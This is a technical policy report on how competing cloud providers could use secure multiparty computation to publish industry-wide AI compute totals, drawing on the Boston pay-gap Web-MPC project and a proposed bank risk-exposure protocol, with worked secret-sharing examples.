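# Secure multiparty computation of industry-wide AI compute totals by competing cloud providers

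## Industry-wide compute totals and how a secure sum works

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a joint result without learning anything about each other's inputs beyond what the result implies. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the common example of voting, in which people compute the outcome without showing each other their ballots. The simplest such protocol is the secure sum, which outputs only the sum of the parties' private numbers.

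Cloud providers rent out compute, the processing work that trains and runs AI models. Each provider knows how much its own customers use, but outsiders can only estimate the industry total. With a secure sum, competing providers could in principle publish that total without revealing their customers, capacity or market shares to one another or to the government.

### What a compute total would count

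The easiest quantity to define is installed capacity, meaning the AI chips in a provider's data centers. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

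Chip-hours measure how much chips are used rather than how many there are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so one H100 can perform at most about 7 × 10^18 of these operations in an hour, and real workloads perform fewer.

Providers could also count training runs above some size, such as 10^26 operations, which would take at least 14 million H100-hours. Each provider would compare its customers' runs with the threshold in-house and enter only a count, so the joint computation would still be a sum. But a developer can split one run between two clouds and stay under the threshold at both. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes a regulatory role for cloud providers, gives this tactic as a reason for common reporting rules across them. A total in chip-hours would include the split run but wouldn't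 show that the two halves belonged together.

Providers already keep most of the records. Customers often pay by the chip-hour, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out, so providers need to track chip-hours to bill accurately. AI developers keep their own records, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects the leading ones to track compute "meticulously" because a big training run takes months of planning and a reservation of dedicated hardware. Sorting the hours by purpose is harder. A provider may be able to tell training from inference (running a finished model for its users) by the network traffic, because an inference cluster constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads local data.

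Operations are also hard to count consistently. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) noted that there was no standard for measuring compute use, so even developers who wanted to make checkable claims could not make comparable ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run that its developer declares at 10^25 operations may have actually taken 1.5 × 10^25. One honest provider could therefore report 50% more operations than another for the same job, and if one cloud provider rents chips from another and rents them out again, both could report the job.

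### What outsiders already know

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest US data-center companies or "hyperscalers", held 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from its own TPU chips. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. All the hyperscalers except Meta are also major cloud providers. At the time of these estimates, Meta had no cloud division and rented some capacity from others, so a secure sum among the top five cloud providers would probably not include it.

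All of these figures are inferred, because companies rarely disclose what chips they bought. Epoch AI starts from the chip makers' revenue and divides it among the buyers using analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. The estimates shift a little from one release to the next. An earlier Epoch AI post put the same five companies at about two-thirds of the total, up from around 60% at the start of 2024.

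The ownership shares stop at the end of 2025, which makes them old for such a fast-growing industry. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, calculates that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Liang's (2026) report on Epoch's data, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, fits that pace. It puts more than 60 large data centers at about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of deployed compute. That implies about 44 million worldwide, up from about 20 million seven months earlier. This is only a rough check because the count includes both running sites and sites under construction.

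The evidence on the hyperscalers' share is weaker. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, an investor's blog post (Tunguz, 2026), puts their purchases at $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in quarterly data-center sales, or 56%. That figure excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. The industry still looks very concentrated, but it is unclear whether the 71% has since risen or fallen.

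Estimates of who uses AI compute are much less certain than estimates of who owns it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) put Google DeepMind's compute at 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The interval is wide because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and everything else. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half of the world's operating supply.

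A secure total of installed capacity would mostly refine an estimate that people can already make from Nvidia's financial accounts. A secure total of chip-hours by purpose, or of large training runs, would provide new information.

### Who would want the total

Governments planning for AI need to know how fast the inputs are growing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares this with the climate scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and cites the Cold War "missile gap", when wrong estimates of Soviet missiles led the United States to build more of its own. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls for "aggregated and anonymized" usage data so that governments can see who lacks access to compute and whether the market is moving toward monopoly. A single total is enough to track growth, but assessing access and competition requires a breakdown,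 at least by type of customer.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how each leading company divides its compute among training, experiments, outside customers and internal AI agents, because a shift toward those agents could mean that AI is doing more of the research. Industry-wide totals for these categories would show the trend without revealing which company was driving it.

A total is much less useful for enforcement. To penalise a company for an unsafe training run, a regulator has to know which company it was, which is why US reporting proposals would require names. A total is also a poor check on hidden projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data-center operator adds up its declared and verified uses to show that too little capacity remains for a forbidden run. This can work for one data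 center, but across the whole industry, a 5% gap in the accounts at the end of 2025 would have left a million H100-equivalents unexplained. Epoch estimates that a million is enough for dozens of simultaneous GPT-4-scale training runs.

Some people would rather have individual figures than an industry-wide total. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that AI companies could publish the training compute of each model right away. A secure sum is meant for cases where companies could publish these figures but won't.

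### What the providers would want to hide

A rival that knew a provider's capacity and how much of it was in use could tell when that provider was short of chips and set prices accordingly. Large customers could use the same knowledge to bargain. Nvidia, which sells to all the providers, would want to know how quickly each one is moving work onto chips of its own design.

A few cloud customers are so large that a provider's figure also partly reveals their confidential compute use. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. If Oracle's chip-hours jumped in some quarter, Anthropic could reasonably guess that OpenAI was using more compute.

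Providers may want to keep their figures from the government for security reasons, not only because they dislike regulation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which favours reporting, warns that a regulator holding every provider's figures would be a uniquely attractive target for commercial and foreign spies, and that even a staff member who left the regulator for a competing firm could do damage. A provider could therefore object to the government holding this data even if it trusted the current officials.

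### The adding clerk

Cryptographers define the security of a secure sum by comparing it with an ideal case, in which each provider privately gives its number to a clerk they all trust. The clerk adds the numbers, announces the total and forgets the rest. Nobody can bribe, hack or subpoena her. A method of computing the sum is secure if a party that takes part learns nothing it could not have worked out from its own number and the clerk's announcement.

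The definition is weaker than it may seem, because a protocol that imitated the clerk perfectly would share her two weaknesses. She believes whatever figures she is given, and the people who hear the total can use arithmetic to try to infer the individual figures.

The usual way to do without her is secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces called shares. Suppose a provider's secret is 12 and all arithmetic is modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits. The provider picks two shares at random between 0 and 99, say 37 and 81. The third share must then be 94, because the three add up to 212, whose last two digits are 12. The provider sends one share to each of three operators, the organisations that run the servers.

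An operator who holds 37 has learned nothing, because 37 was a random draw. Two operators who put 37 and 81 together have still learned nothing. If the secret were 50, the missing share would be 32, and if it were 7, the missing share would be 89. Every secret from 0 to 99 fits exactly one third share, and all are as likely as they were before. No amount of computing power helps, since there is no code to break. (The network links that carry the shares do need ordinary encryption.)

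A second provider splits its secret, 30, into 55, 8 and 67. Each operator adds the two shares it holds and publishes only the sum.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the first provider's 12 | 37 | 81 | 94 | 12 |
| Shares of the second provider's 30 | 55 | 8 | 67 | 30 |
| What each operator publishes | 92 | 89 | 61 | 42 |

The published numbers add up to 242, which gives 42, the true total. No operator has seen the 12 or the 30. The method works because adding down the columns and then across gives the same answer as adding across and then down.

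A real system would need a far larger modulus, because in this example a true total of 142 would also come out as 42. A modulus of 2^128 is large enough for any compute total now foreseeable. MPC can slow a complicated calculation down enormously, but a sum takes little work because each provider sends three numbers and each operator does some addition.

### What can still go wrong

Cryptographers call a party semi-honest if it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. An operator who saves and studies every share is semi-honest. The scheme above is secure against any one such operator, but it fails if all three pool their shares, because 37, 81 and 94 together reveal the 12. A group that secretly pools its knowledge like this is called a coalition.

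A malicious party may break the protocol in any way. If operator C publishes 71 instead of 61, for example, the total comes out as 52 and nobody can tell it is wrong. Protocols that withstand malicious parties attach check values to the shares, so that a tampered result fails a test. These protocols take more work to build and run.

Even these stronger protocols give the providers no more than the clerk would. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) provides useful terms for the problems that remain. It uses "structured transparency" for arrangements that let people use information in agreed ways and prevent other uses, and it breaks the problem into parts.

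Input privacy protects each party's figure while the others process it. MPC provides this, and the operators in the example never saw a secret.

Output privacy protects against working back from the published result to a party's figure. The example lacks this protection because the first provider can subtract its own 12 from 42 to get its rival's 30, even though the cryptography worked correctly. With five providers, subtraction yields only the sum of the other four, but this gives less protection than it appears to because Google's share is so large and Epoch's estimates are so easy to look up. Trask and colleagues point to differential privacy, which adds random noise to a result and strictly limits what anyone can infer about a single input. That suits a census, but in a sum of five numbers, enough noise to hide Google's contribution would obscure much of the total.

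Input verification means checking that the figure a party enters is true, or at least within allowed limits. A digital signature can prove that a number came from Microsoft, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a number lies in some range without revealing it. It is harder to verify that the number matches what happened in the data center. Trask and colleagues thought input verification was probably unnecessary in one of their examples, pooling readings from home energy meters, because nobody involved had a reason to falsify data. Cloud providers do have reasons. They might understate their figures if they feared regulation or overstate them to attract investors.

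The same framework also includes output verification, which would catch operator C's false 71, and flow governance, which determines who may change the rules later, for example by asking the operators for a second, finer total.

Several of the same researchers applied this vocabulary to AI in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023). Their cases include outside scrutiny of models, checks that a company has deployed the model it had audited, and joint control of a model by several parties, but not a compute total. Practical trials have also focused on uses other than compute totals. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Falcon, Wagh and colleagues) describes a pilot with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic that tested protected hardware for evaluating a model.

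As of December 2026, no group of cloud providers appears to have used MPC to compute an industry compute total, and nobody appears to have published a detailed design for doing so. The closest proposal is in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which calls for aggregated usage data but gives no cryptographic method for producing it. Other industries do have working examples. Boston employers, for instance, used MPC to combine their payroll figures and measure the pay gap between men and women.

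## The Boston pay-gap computation

In 2013 Boston's mayor, Thomas Menino, set up a task force on women in the workforce. The next year his successor, Marty Walsh, created the Boston Women's Workforce Council to continue the task force's work. The council asked employers to sign the 100% Talent Compact, a pledge to look into the causes of the pay gap, try to close it, and contribute pay data to a report on the city's progress. A third party would collect the data, and the report would not identify any employer. More than 200 companies eventually signed.

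The council couldn't find a third party that would accept liability for a leak. Even the major local university that had originally taken on the study wouldn't, according to Bestavros, Lapets and Varia (2017), in *User-Centric Distributed Solutions for Privacy-Preserving Analytics*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *DE-ID 201 Webinar Meeting Notes* (2019) record a talk in which the same research team said the lawyers feared that 200 companies and their employees could sue after a single hack. Deleting the companies' names wouldn't have helped much, because many were publicly traded and anyone could match the headcount and salary bill in a file to a company's published accounts.

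Employers supported the study but worried about the legal and commercial risks of handing over payroll data, as Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024) found when they interviewed people on both sides of the project for *PETs in Practice*. The effort stalled for more than a year before Boston University's Hariri Institute for Computing, which already worked with the city, proposed MPC. Its researchers spent nearly two years discussing the design, using whiteboards and slides to explain secret sharing to executives, personnel managers and lawyers.

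### How the masks work

Personnel staff would enter the data on different days, using a web browser and a spreadsheet, which ruled out most existing software. *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes two MPC systems that the team considered and rejected. One needed two servers online at the same time, and the council had nobody who could run one. The university could have run the council's server, but employers would then have had to trust the university alone. Three operators outside the United States ran the other system as a service, and American employers might not have known what legal remedy they had if the operators colluded.

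The team instead wrote its own system, Web-MPC. The council starts a session by generating a public and a private RSA key in a browser. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The council puts the public key on the university's server and keeps the private key.

Suppose three employers enter the total pay of their female managers as 23, 41 and 8 million dollars. As in the earlier example, all arithmetic is modulo 100. The first employer's browser draws a random number, 90, called a mask. It adds the mask to 23, which gives 113, keeps the last two digits, and sends 13 to the university's server. It also encrypts the mask under the council's public key and sends the result to the same server, which stores it but can't decrypt it. The other two browsers do the same with their own masks.

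| | True figure | Mask | Masked figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 23 | 90 | 13 |
| Second employer | 41 | 15 | 56 |
| Third employer | 8 | 58 | 66 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 72 | 63 | 35 |
| Who can read the column | Each employer, its own row | Council | University |

When the session closes, the server adds up the masked figures and gets 35. It sends this sum and the three encrypted masks to the council. The council's browser decrypts the masks, adds them to get 63, and subtracts to get 35 − 63 = −28, which is 72 modulo 100, the true total. The masks the council sees are only random numbers, and the masked figures the university sees look just as random without the masks, so the university doesn't even learn the total.

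This is secret sharing with two shares, the mask and the masked figure. Unlike the three-operator scheme, it requires only one organisation to run a server. The other can do its part in a browser, at the start and end.

The real form was a table modelled on one that US employers already fill in for the federal government, with pay broken down by gender, ethnicity and job level. The browser masked each cell separately. Web-MPC can compute only sums, including weighted ones, but this was enough because the council could calculate averages and ratios from the totals, which it was allowed to see anyway.

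Sessions stayed open for about two weeks on average. Employers could submit at any time during a session, and a new submission replaced the old one. In the textbook secure sum, by contrast, participants pass a running total from one to the next, so everyone has to be available and one correction means starting again. The server did not release a result until at least five employers had submitted.

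### What employers had to trust

Employers' figures are safe only if the university and the council do not collude. The 2016 report assumes that at most one party is corrupt and that this party is semi-honest. If the university sent the council the first employer's 13, the council could subtract the mask of 90 and recover the 23. It could do this for every cell of every employer's table, and no employer would be able to tell. The server could keep a running total and discard each masked figure as it arrived, but Lapets and colleagues point out that this would make the theft harder without preventing it.

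The designers thought the assumption reasonable because neither organisation had anything to gain. The council had started the study and wanted it to succeed, and the institute depended on its reputation for integrity. Holding raw payroll data would also have exposed either of them to the risk of lawsuits that had deterred everyone else. Bestavros and colleagues add that cryptographers usually analyse a protocol as if the parties ran it only once, whereas a long-running organisation has its future reputation to lose.

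This argument is hard to dispute for payroll data, but it is specific to these two organisations and would have to be made again for any other pair. It is weaker where the data is worth a lot of money. It also relies on the law to keep the two halves of the data apart, and a court or legislature could in principle order both organisations to hand over their halves.

Some employers weren't satisfied with the cryptography and asked the university and the council to sign non-disclosure agreements, even though the masked data the employers were sending carried no usable information. The designers thought a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties would have protected employers better.

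Cheating was also possible without collusion. The masking happens in the employer's browser, but the browser runs code from the university's server. Someone who altered that code could make the page send the true figures while looking the same. This would break the assumption that everybody follows the protocol. Lapets, Dak Albab and colleagues say in *Role-Based Ecosystem for the Design, Development, and Deployment* that the issue came up in discussions with employers. Publishing the source code helps only if someone checks that the page matches it. The team suggested splitting the delivery of the code among several organisations.

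The server ran on Amazon Web Services, so Amazon's computers were delivering the code too. Boston employers had little reason to mind this.

### One key for all the masks

The university's database held the masked figures in readable form and the masks in encrypted form. Anyone with a copy of the database and the council's private RSA key could therefore unmask everything, and the university could do so without the council's help if it broke the key. Lapets and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the server didn't need to be secure, because reading its contents revealed no employer's data, but this is true only while the key remains secure.

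An RSA public key contains a large number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. The 2016 report gives the length of this number as 1,024 bits, which was already short at the time. McPherrin (2026) notes in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* that the web's certificate system abandoned 1,024-bit RSA over a decade ago.

Public factoring records have since moved much closer to that length. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. On September 3, Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number, which *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported the same day. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with the help of the AI model Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that he used idle graphics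 chips and said that 1,024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of such chips.

As of December 1, 2026, the public record for factoring an RSA key was still 896 bits. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates from the standard running-time formula that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than an 896-bit key. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit key is only about 30 times harder. The 1,024-bit figure may now be too high, because Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that DeepMind's agents and the cryptographers working with them found a more efficient method in November.

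Someone who copied the database in 2015 could thus probably pay to decrypt it within the next few years, if they can't already. Few people would bother for payroll totals more than a decade old, but a foreign intelligence service might well do so for a cloud provider's capacity, particularly as one key protects every contributor in a session. Longer keys remove the immediate problem. The plain three-operator scheme has no such database, though a spy who recorded the encrypted links between providers and operators might still be able to decrypt the recordings later. The 1,024-bit figure applies to the software used in the 2015 and 2016 rounds. According to the multiparty group's *WEB-MPC* code page, a later version runs on JIFF, the Boston team's more general MPC library, so its encryption may differ.

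### The results

About 40 employers took part in the university's pilot in June 2015. In 2016, 69 took part, with 113,000 employees and $11 billion in annual pay. In the data, women in greater Boston earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, according to the Hariri Institute for Computing's *BU Today Profiles BWWC Partnership with Institute*.

The 2017 round covered 166,705 employees at 114 employers, about 16% of the area's workforce. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that white women earned 75 cents for each dollar a white man earned, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The gap was wider than the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated. A compute total would serve roughly the same purpose, using companies' own records to correct outside estimates.

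The council has continued to measure the gap every two years. In December 2023 it announced that the gap had shrunk by 30% (Boston University, *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*, 2023). By 2025 the latest figure was 79 cents for all women, 46 cents for Black women and 48 cents for Hispanic women, the last two both lower than in 2017. It is hard to know how much of this is a change in pay, because the set of employers also changed from round to round. An analyst with the raw data could limit the comparison to employers who took part in both rounds. With masked data, someone has to build that comparison into the software beforehand.

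Massachusetts then adopted the method for the whole state. A 2024 law requires employers with 100 or more workers to submit wage data, which the state publishes only in aggregate. The state chose Boston University to build the platform, and the partnership began in January 2025, according to the university's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close*. When the university presented the platform that May, the state had published a first report on workforce makeup, but the wage reports were still in progress.

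In the statewide design, employers still send masked totals to the university, but the masks go to an independent third party. The third party adds up the masks and sends the university only their sum, which the university uses to compute the final result itself. If the masks go directly to the third party, no single database holds both the masked totals and the masks, so someone who steals the university's data can no longer unmask it just by breaking a key. The two organisations could still collude to unmask the totals.

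Unlike the Boston employers, who volunteered, employers covered by the state law have to report their data, but the state settled for seeing only the totals. That is encouraging for a compute total, although a regulator looking for a dangerous training run has more need for company names than a state that wants to know the average pay gap.

### A number that was too large

In March 2018 the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce reused Web-MPC for its Pacesetters Initiative, which encourages large companies to buy from local minority-owned businesses. Nine firms each entered four numbers over one week. The software accepted numbers only up to 2^32 − 1 (about 4.29 billion), and one firm had a larger number to enter.

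The team responded by switching to a larger modulus, 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion). But the other firms had already submitted their shares, and shares made for one modulus give wrong results under another. In the small example, the first employer's 23 became a mask of 90 and a masked figure of 13. Subtracting 90 from 13 gives 23 modulo 100 but 923 modulo 1,000. To convert the shares correctly, someone has to know whether adding the mask brought the total to at least 100, which it did if the masked figure is smaller than the mask. The university holds one of these numbers and the council holds the other. If the council simply learned which was larger, it could infer that 90 plus the secret reached 100, so the secret is at least 10.

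Web-MPC can't make such a comparison in secret because it only adds. The team used JIFF, which can run any computation on shares, to rebuild all the shares under MPC mid-session. Lapets and colleagues report that this exposed nothing about the other submissions. The team did learn that one firm's figure was above the old limit, but considered this lower bound harmless because anyone could infer it from the firm's public earnings reports.

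A compute total could easily run into the same limit. Google's estimated 5 million H100-equivalents, running around the clock for three months, would produce about 11 billion chip-hours, more than twice what a 32-bit field can hold. A provider that reported an overflow would reveal that it had used the equivalent of at least 2 million H100s continuously. Using a larger field takes almost no extra effort if the designers choose it at the start.

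Ordinary data-entry mistakes are worse than the Pacesetters firm's problem, because that firm at least knew something had gone wrong. If the third employer in the example had typed 80 instead of 8, the council would have seen only a wrong total. In a normal survey, an analyst who notices that one company entered dollars where the others entered thousands can phone that company. Masking the data prevents this check. Even if the total is obviously absurd, the council can't tell whose entry to remove, and Lapets and colleagues say that recovery is often impossible.

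The Boston team therefore had the web page warn users about suspicious entries before masking, while the true figures were still on their own screens. Anyone who noticed an error during the session could resubmit. The team also held training sessions. It couldn't freely watch how people used the page, because ordinary web-tracking tools would have weakened the privacy guarantees. *From Usability to Secure Computing and Back Again*, by Qin, Lapets and colleagues, describes how the team collected the usage statistics under MPC as well.

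More checks are possible after masking, but someone has to think of them before the session opens. The Future of Privacy Forum notes record the team's view that any quality check one can write as an algorithm can also run under MPC, and cryptographic proofs can show that a hidden entry lies within agreed limits. Himmelsbach and colleagues found that the council also couldn't add an indicator once a session had begun. This was partly an advantage for the employers, since they could see exactly what the council would compute before deciding to take part.

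### From 114 employers to five providers

An employer in the 2017 round that subtracted its own payroll from the total learned only the combined payroll of 113 others. If five cloud providers took part, the same subtraction would leave the sum of only four, which would hide each provider's figure much less well. The 2016 report acknowledges that privacy improves as more contributors join, but it doesn't calculate how much a result reveals. MIT researchers later faced that problem with only six firms. Five providers would just meet Boston's minimum of five contributors, so any one of them could prevent publication by staying out.

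That minimum also ignores company size. It would treat five equal companies the same as one giant and four small ones, although in the second case the total is nearly the giant's own figure. It doesn't apply to individual cells either. An employer with no one in a category still enters a masked zero, so a cell with 114 submissions could describe a single company, and neither the university nor the council would know. With so many employers this was probably a minor risk, at least for the broader categories. But a count of very large training runs at five cloud providers could easily have only one entry above zero.

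The trust assumption may be the hardest part to carry over. In Boston, two organisations helped the project and had no use for the raw data. Cloud providers would want to know each other's capacity, and a government agency acting as one of the two organisations might want to know it as well. Hosting would also be a problem, because Amazon and the other obvious companies to rent a server from would be contributors this time.

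In the webinar, somebody asked the Boston team what to do if you trust none of the organisations running the computation. They answered that you could become one of them. Web-MPC avoided this because most of the 114 employers couldn't run a server for two weeks, but the five technology companies could, since running servers is already their business.

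## Three US banks: a sum with no outside operator

If the contributors do all the computing themselves, they don't have to trust an outside operator. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed this for banks, which would add up their risk exposures among themselves and publish only the totals.

The idea came from the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, even the insurer AIG and the investment bank Lehman Brothers didn't have to tell any regulator how heavily they had borrowed or how exposed they were to particular trading partners. Industry-wide totals might have given some warning. But financial firms can rarely patent their methods, so they rely on secrecy, and a bank that published its positions would have helped its competitors. Cloud providers have much the same problem with their capacity figures.

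### Masks that cancel

The protocol has two rounds. Each bank starts with a private figure between 0 and 1. In the first round, each bank sends a different random number to each of the other two over a private link. In the second round, each bank adds the random numbers it received to its private figure, subtracts the ones it sent, and publishes the result. Anyone can then add up the published values. Each random number has been added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel, leaving the sum of the private figures.

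Abbe and colleagues give an example with three banks whose figures are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The arithmetic is modulo 3, which here means adding or subtracting 3 until the result is at least 0 and less than 3.

| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private figure | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Random numbers received | 1.1 and 0.3 | 1.4 and 2.9 | 2.1 and 2.3 |
| Random numbers sent | 1.4 and 2.1 | 1.1 and 2.3 | 0.3 and 2.9 |
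| Published value | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Bank 1, for example, computes 0.1 + 1.4 − 3.5 = −2, which is 1 modulo 3. The three published values add up to 3.6, or 0.6 modulo 3, the true total.

Bank 1 can try to work backwards from bank 2's published 1.1. It knows the two numbers it swapped with bank 2, and removing them leaves 0.8. This is bank 2's figure plus the difference between the numbers that banks 2 and 3 swapped, which bank 1 never saw. That difference is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3, so bank 1 learns nothing about bank 2's figure from the 0.8. Bank 1 can do the same to bank 3's value and get 2.7. If it adds the two results, the unknown difference cancels and leaves 0.5, the combined figure of banks 2 and 3.

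Abbe and colleagues prove that no bank learns more than the total and what follows from it, assuming that nobody colludes or cheats. The masks also give some protection that the theorem doesn't cover, against semi-honest banks that collude. If two of four banks pooled everything they had seen, they would still lack the numbers the other two swapped, so they would learn only those two banks' combined figure, which they could already work out from the total. In Boston, by contrast, the university and the council could together have uncovered every employer's data.

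Cheating is a bigger problem, because the banks publish their values one after another. If bank 3 waits until the others have published 1 and 1.1, it can work out the total before anyone else and keep it to itself by publishing nothing. It can also choose the total. To change it from 0.6 to 0.5, bank 3 publishes 1.4 instead of 1.5, and nobody can tell because both values look random. The standard remedy is for every bank to first publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its value without revealing it. Bank 3 could then no longer adjust its value after seeing the others', but it could still withhold it at the end.

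*Cryptography and the Economics of Supervisory Information* (Flood, Katz and colleagues, 2013) calls this kind of walkout relatively benign because the parties can often deal with it outside the protocol, for instance by contract. But a walkout still ruins the result for everyone, and the banks would have to start again. Without bank 3's value, the other two published values add up to 2.1, although those banks' figures add up to only 0.3. Each bank also has to respond twice, whereas the Boston employers could submit whenever they liked and then had nothing more to do.

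The number of messages also grows quickly as participants are added. Five providers would need 20 random numbers for each total, while the 114 employers in Boston's 2017 round would have needed 12,882. Even that is very little work for computers.

### The real-estate loans

To illustrate the method, Abbe and colleagues used the real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from June 1986 to December 2010. They took each bank's outstanding loans at the end of every quarter, generated the random numbers, and computed the values each bank would have published. The three resulting series look like noise, but they add up to the true total in every quarter.

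This was a demonstration using data that was already public. US bank holding companies report these loans to the Federal Reserve, which releases the figures after a delay. Abbe and colleagues suggested that banks might agree to publish the total sooner if nobody could see their individual figures.

They allowed for up to $10 trillion in loans per bank and did the arithmetic modulo $30 trillion, which avoided the overflow that the Boston team ran into. They also drew new random masks every quarter, which matters a lot for any total that providers publish regularly. If a bank reused its masks, anyone could see how much its loans had changed since the previous quarter, because its published value would change by the same amount.

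Abbe and colleagues go too far when they write that nobody can "reverse-engineer" such measures to learn about individual firms. Their own proof shows how one bank can derive the combined figure of the other two. JPMorgan could subtract its own loans from the total and know exactly how much Bank of America and Wells Fargo had lent between them. If it could also estimate Wells Fargo's loans to within $10 billion, it would know Bank of America's to within $10 billion.

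A series of totals reveals more than a single total. Flood and colleagues describe a university that publishes the average salary in each department every month. If a department's only change is that it hires one professor, anyone who knows the number of staff can compute the new professor's salary. Similarly, if only one of the three banks took over a mortgage lender in some quarter, the jump in the total would roughly show the size of the lender's loan book. If a cloud provider opened a huge data center in a quarter when little else changed, the jump in the compute total would roughly show the data center's capacity.

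### Measuring concentration

A total can't show whether one firm dominates the market. Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and 0.2 for five equal firms. Regulators could use it to see whether the cloud market is becoming more concentrated without asking for each provider's share.

Abbe and colleagues note that two secure sums are enough to compute the Herfindahl index. The first gives the banks their total, 0.6 in the example. Each bank divides its own figure by the total to get its market share, which is one-sixth, one-third or one-half. It then squares its share and enters the square in the second secure sum, which gives 1/36 + 1/9 + 1/4, or about 0.39.

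With three banks, however, the two sums together reveal almost everything the protocol was supposed to hide, even though each sum is perfectly secure. Bank 1 already knows that the other two figures add up to 0.5. From the index and the total, it can also work out that their squares add up to 0.13. The only pair of numbers that fits both is 0.2 and 0.3. Bank 1 can't tell from the arithmetic which figure belongs to which bank, but it surely knows which competitor is bigger.

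Flood and colleagues explain that this happens because every published statistic further constrains the hidden data, and enough of them determine it completely. Five providers would be safer than three banks, since each would have two equations for four unknown figures, but every extra breakdown or index would narrow the possibilities. The banks could avoid part of the problem by publishing the index and keeping the total secret. They would then have to multiply and divide hidden numbers, which requires a more complicated protocol than the secure sum.

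Outsiders can also use the index to estimate the largest firm's share, which always lies between the index and its square root. An index of 0.39 puts that share between 39% and 62%. Adding enough noise to hide the firm would spoil both the index and the total. Flood and colleagues write that some firms have "no crowd big enough to hide in". They suggest a weaker guarantee, which would hide changes in a firm's position up to some dollar amount, perhaps the size of the 100th-largest bank. This would completely hide small banks and slightly obscure large ones. It is hard to see an equivalent for an industry with five main firms.

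Other statistics are harder to compute without an outside operator. Measuring how closely two banks' holdings move together requires multiplying one bank's numbers by the other's, and masks that cancel in a sum don't cancel in a product. Abbe and colleagues offer three protocols for this. Two of them need an outside operator, a helper with no data of its own. The third needs no helper but is much slower, and its security depends on encryption such as RSA.

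### Reasons to lie about a hidden number

Abbe and colleagues accept that their protocol can't tell whether a bank has entered its true figure. They say regulators would still need random examinations and severe penalties, as they do for ordinary reports. But they argue that privacy gives banks a strong reason to be truthful. A bank that fears exposure has a motive to disguise its position, but if nobody else will see its figure, lying brings no benefit and could badly damage its reputation.

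The argument works for a firm that wants to hide its own figure and either doesn't mind what the total is or wants it to be accurate. It probably fits most Boston employers, who had little to gain from a wrong estimate of the citywide pay gap. It also fits the three banks fairly well, because the Federal Reserve later publishes their individual figures. Anyone could then compare these with the earlier total and see that somebody had lied.

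However, firms often do care about the total. Suppose regulators would restrict lending if the total in the example went above 0.55. Bank 3 could avoid the restrictions by entering 0.2 instead of 0.3, which would lower the total to 0.5. Privacy doesn't remove this motive. It also makes lying safer, because bank 3's reputation would suffer only if somebody found out, and the protocol hides the one number that would expose the lie.

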